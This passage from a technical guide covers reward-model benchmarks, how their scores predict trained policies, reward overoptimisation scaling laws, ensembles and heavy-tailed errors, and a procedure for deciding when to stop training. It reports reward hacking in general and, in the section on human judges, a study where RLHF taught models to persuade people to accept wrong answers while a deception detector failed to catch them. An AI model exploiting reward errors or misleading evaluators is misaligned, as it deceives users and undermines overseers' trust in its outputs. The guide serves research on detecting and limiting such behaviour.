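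|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72 billion), as a judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The table dates from 2025, and current language models would probably do better as judges. The precise-instruction test has only 160 prompts, so a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

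RM-Bench, published in 2024, tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and whether style affects its scores. It includes plainer and more elaborate versions of right and wrong answers, so the wrong answer is sometimes longer and better formatted. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench both take their prompts from existing tests, including some that developers use to judge finished language models. That can make a benchmark look better at predicting results on those tests than it is.

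*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The best reward model in the study, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of them. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Given a right and a wrong response to the same prompt, Athene-RM-70B picked the right one 69% of the time. A baseline that favours long responses did so 46% of the time.

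With 32 answers to each prompt, the researchers could also test best-of-n sampling. On a programming test, many reward models did worse when choosing from more programs. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct program, but also a faulty one that the reward model scores too highly.

### From test scores to trained policies

A benchmark is useful if a reward model's score on it predicts how good a policy optimised against that model will be. Researchers have checked this by optimising policies against many reward models.

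| Study | Optimisation | Reward models | Judge of the result | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Direct preference optimisation | 9 | 12,190 Arena votes | 0.77 for PPE |
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 samples | 113 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 for RewardBench 2 |
| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 17 | Nine standard tests | Weak for RewardBench 2 |

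Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. Each of their nine reward models scored 16 answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the others and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days. The best copy scored 1,216 and the original Llama scored 1,178, which implies that the copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four copies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

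A reward model's accuracy on single Arena votes predicted the outcome best, while its accuracy in ranking 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value. Its score in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but the researchers had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation to learn from.

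With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures, so the best ones may have scored well by chance. PPE and the final judgement both relied on Arena votes, so the study doesn't show that PPE would predict what other users want. Frick was first author of the work that produced the two top reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B.

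Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores could be used to identify poor reward models for reinforcement learning but not to rank good ones. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they were derived from the same base model as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Those policies roughly matched one trained by direct preference optimisation, which averaged 60.3 on the tests, compared with 54.1 before training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models had started from a different version of Llama, and these often failed to improve the policy. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

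### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between the scores. Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and C is truly best, B second and A worst. The table shows two possible reward models.

| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Push towards C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
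| Accurate, small gaps | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.003 |
| Less accurate, large gaps | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.100 |

In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, each update raises an answer's number in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward above the average. For C, that product is ⅓ × 0.01 with the accurate reward model and ⅓ × 0.30 with the less accurate one, so the policy learns to write C about 30 times faster with the less accurate model.

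Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They measure the variance of the rewards a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every output correctly.

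To test the idea, researchers treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against various reward models. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the differences in variance did not simply reflect different units.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on outputs in a public dataset |
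|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first few passes through the data, training on some learned rewards even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. It correlated most strongly with a combination of the two, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the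 policy.

High variance doesn't make up for inaccurate rankings. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the fastest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. In longer runs, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than the one trained on the true reward, and some got worse.

This helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, as Razin and colleagues prove. For reinforcement learning, developers should measure both accuracy and variance on outputs from the policy they plan to train. Of the three learned reward models in the table, the one trained on the public dataset looks best when tested on that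 dataset and worst when tested on the policy's own outputs.

### When optimisation starts to hurt

None of these tests shows how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties ranging from heavy to light, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased further, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the learned reward became anti-correlated with their preferences. When the team picked summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap score, quality also rose and then fell, but it peaked sooner and at a lower level.

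Measuring such curves precisely takes a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

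They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. Both α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

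For best-of-n, we can calculate the distance without running anything. Rank all possible outputs by reward and let u be the share that score below a given output. Under the starting model, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability density at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, and since log u averages −1/n among the chosen outputs,

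KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, the KL divergence is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit when we use natural logarithms), so d is about 1.8. The table shows what the best-of-n formula predicts for two made-up reward models, both with α = 1.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward if β = 0.2 | Gold reward if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
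| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 still helps a little with the better reward model, but it undoes a fifth of the improvement with the worse one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

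Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it is still subject to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits its results, which used GPT-4's choices in place of people's.

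### Why the curve turns down

Random errors in the learned reward explain why the true reward lags behind it, but not why the true reward falls. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output whose learned reward is 2 points above average then has a true reward that is, on average, 1 point above average. Choosing outputs with higher learned rewards would still raise the true reward, but only half as fast as the learned reward.

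Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly comes from outputs unlike those in the comparisons. For example, a reward model that has learned to give longer outputs higher scores may keep doing so well past the point where extra length helps.

Their experiment leaves out mistakes by human labellers, because the gold model always labelled the output it scored higher as the better one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with smaller, publicly available models and reversed 25% of the labels. They chose that rate because human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. But if 25% of labels are wrong, two independent labels for the same comparison agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Their data were therefore noisier than the InstructGPT comparisons and about as noisy as Anthropic's early ones.

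Researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points and tried several ways of combining their scores. In this example, one of the five badly overrates a strange answer.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Strange | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

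The strange answer still has the higher average score, but the good one scores higher under both cautious rules. Similarly, when Coste and colleagues used reward models trained on the noisy labels to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging led to overoptimisation and the cautious rules did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

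In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also removed much of the improvement. Ensembles work because random errors affect each model differently. But all five models learned from the same labels, so if those labels had favoured flattery, all five would probably have given it high scores.

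### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

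A policy can raise its average reward by 10 points if the reward for 1% of its outputs is 1,000 points too high. The KL divergence this requires depends on how unlikely such outputs were under the starting model. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, in which the chance of an error above t is 1/t², with a light-tailed one, in which it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of error (t) | Share of outputs with such an error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
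|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

In each case the average reward rises by about 10 points or more. With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small by shifting towards outputs with rarer and larger errors. The penalty then has little effect, although almost all of the policy's outputs are no better than before. With light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, gradually relaxing the penalty keeps improving true quality.

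Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models and mostly found none. Scores for 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found one that scored about 1.9 points above an average output. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

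The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Light tails guarantee good results only if errors are independent of quality, and biases towards length or flattery break that condition. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold rewards fell although nobody had found heavy tails there. Capping the reward of any single output is an easy way to remove the danger from heavy tails. With a cap of 5 points, a policy that makes a huge error 1% of the time would gain at most about 0.05 points on average from those errors.

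### When people can't tell either

In all the experiments with gold models, training can't fool the judge because the policy never optimises against it directly, but human judges can be fooled. If labellers sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is persuasive, the reward model learns to score persuasive wrong answers highly, and the policy learns to write them. People who evaluate the finished policy may make the same mistake as the labellers, so their approval keeps rising.

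*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested RLHF on questions about long passages (the QuALITY dataset) and programming problems (APPS). People had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

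Nobody had told the models to mislead. The researchers also tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It is a leading way to catch models deliberately trained to deceive, but it didn't work on these models.

Without the time limits, someone with an hour and a way to run the program would catch more errors. But paid labellers and ordinary users are often in a hurry too. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also missed factual errors in confident answers, before any training had exploited that weakness. On tasks like these, a rising human approval rate isn't enough evidence that a policy is improving.

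### Slowing overoptimisation

Fresh comparisons attack the cause most directly, because they show the reward model the unfamiliar outputs that the policy has started to write. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model before each one. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

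With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, a policy at d = 10 has a gold reward of 3.1 after one round and 7.3 after four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Because α doesn't change, new comparisons of the same quality wouldn't remove the part of the error that comes from random noise.

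More comparisons of the starting model's outputs help much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the achievable improvement grows only as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is smaller than log M, the policy isn't using all the information in the comparisons. When it is larger, the extra optimisation mostly chases errors. K should therefore grow with log M, which means that doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 extra nats. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1, that is roughly twice as many samples. The formula shows how the limit should grow but not where it starts, since this also depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

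In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. It still explained about 95% when noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest model, though, growth with log M fitted about as well as growth with its square root. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

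Ensembles need several reward models in memory at once, which takes a lot of memory when each has billions of parameters. Duan and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar benefit from one model by estimating a range of strengths for each feature of an output instead of a single value. They report that this substantially reduces overoptimisation. Like an ensemble, the method can only indicate uncertainty where the data leave room for doubt.

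When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid using a learned reward. On the PPE programming test, where reward models picked worse programs when they had more to choose from, running each program's tests would have found the correct ones. This is one reason NVIDIA's recent models get much of their reinforcement learning from checkable tasks and use RLHF only for the rest. A wrong program can also pass every test, but a developer can close that gap by adding a test.

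### Deciding when to stop

A developer can use these results to decide when to stop training. The learned reward alone isn't enough for this, because it usually keeps rising whether or not the policy is improving, so the procedure below adds measurements that the policy isn't directly optimising.

1. Before training, set aside some prompts, including questions with checkable answers, and save the starting model's outputs for all of them.
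2. Save a copy of the policy at regular intervals. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so evenly spaced copies are also roughly evenly spaced in d.
3. For each copy, plot the following against d: the average learned reward, how often people prefer the copy's outputs to the starting model's, the share of checkable answers that are right, and the share of wrong answers that people accept. Average length and the disagreement within an ensemble are cheap to add and may give an earlier warning.
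4. When people's preference seems to level off, have them compare the newest copy directly with the best earlier one, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a smaller change is not a reason to act.

The people in steps 3 and 4 should have more time and better sources than the original labellers had, or they will tend to miss the same things.

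| Learned reward | People's preference | Right answers on checkable questions | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady or rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat | Steady | Pause, and compare the policy's new outputs to retrain the reward model |
| Rising | Falling | Any | Stop and return to the best earlier copy |
| Rising | Rising | Falling, or people accept more wrong answers | Stop, because the policy may be learning to mislead |
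| Flat from the start | Flat | Steady | Check the variance of the rewards, because the reward model may be a slow teacher |

A trial run with a smaller policy can suggest when to check a larger one more often. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They compared only two sizes, so the larger run still needs its own checks, but the KL divergence where the smaller run peaked is a good point to start making them more frequent.
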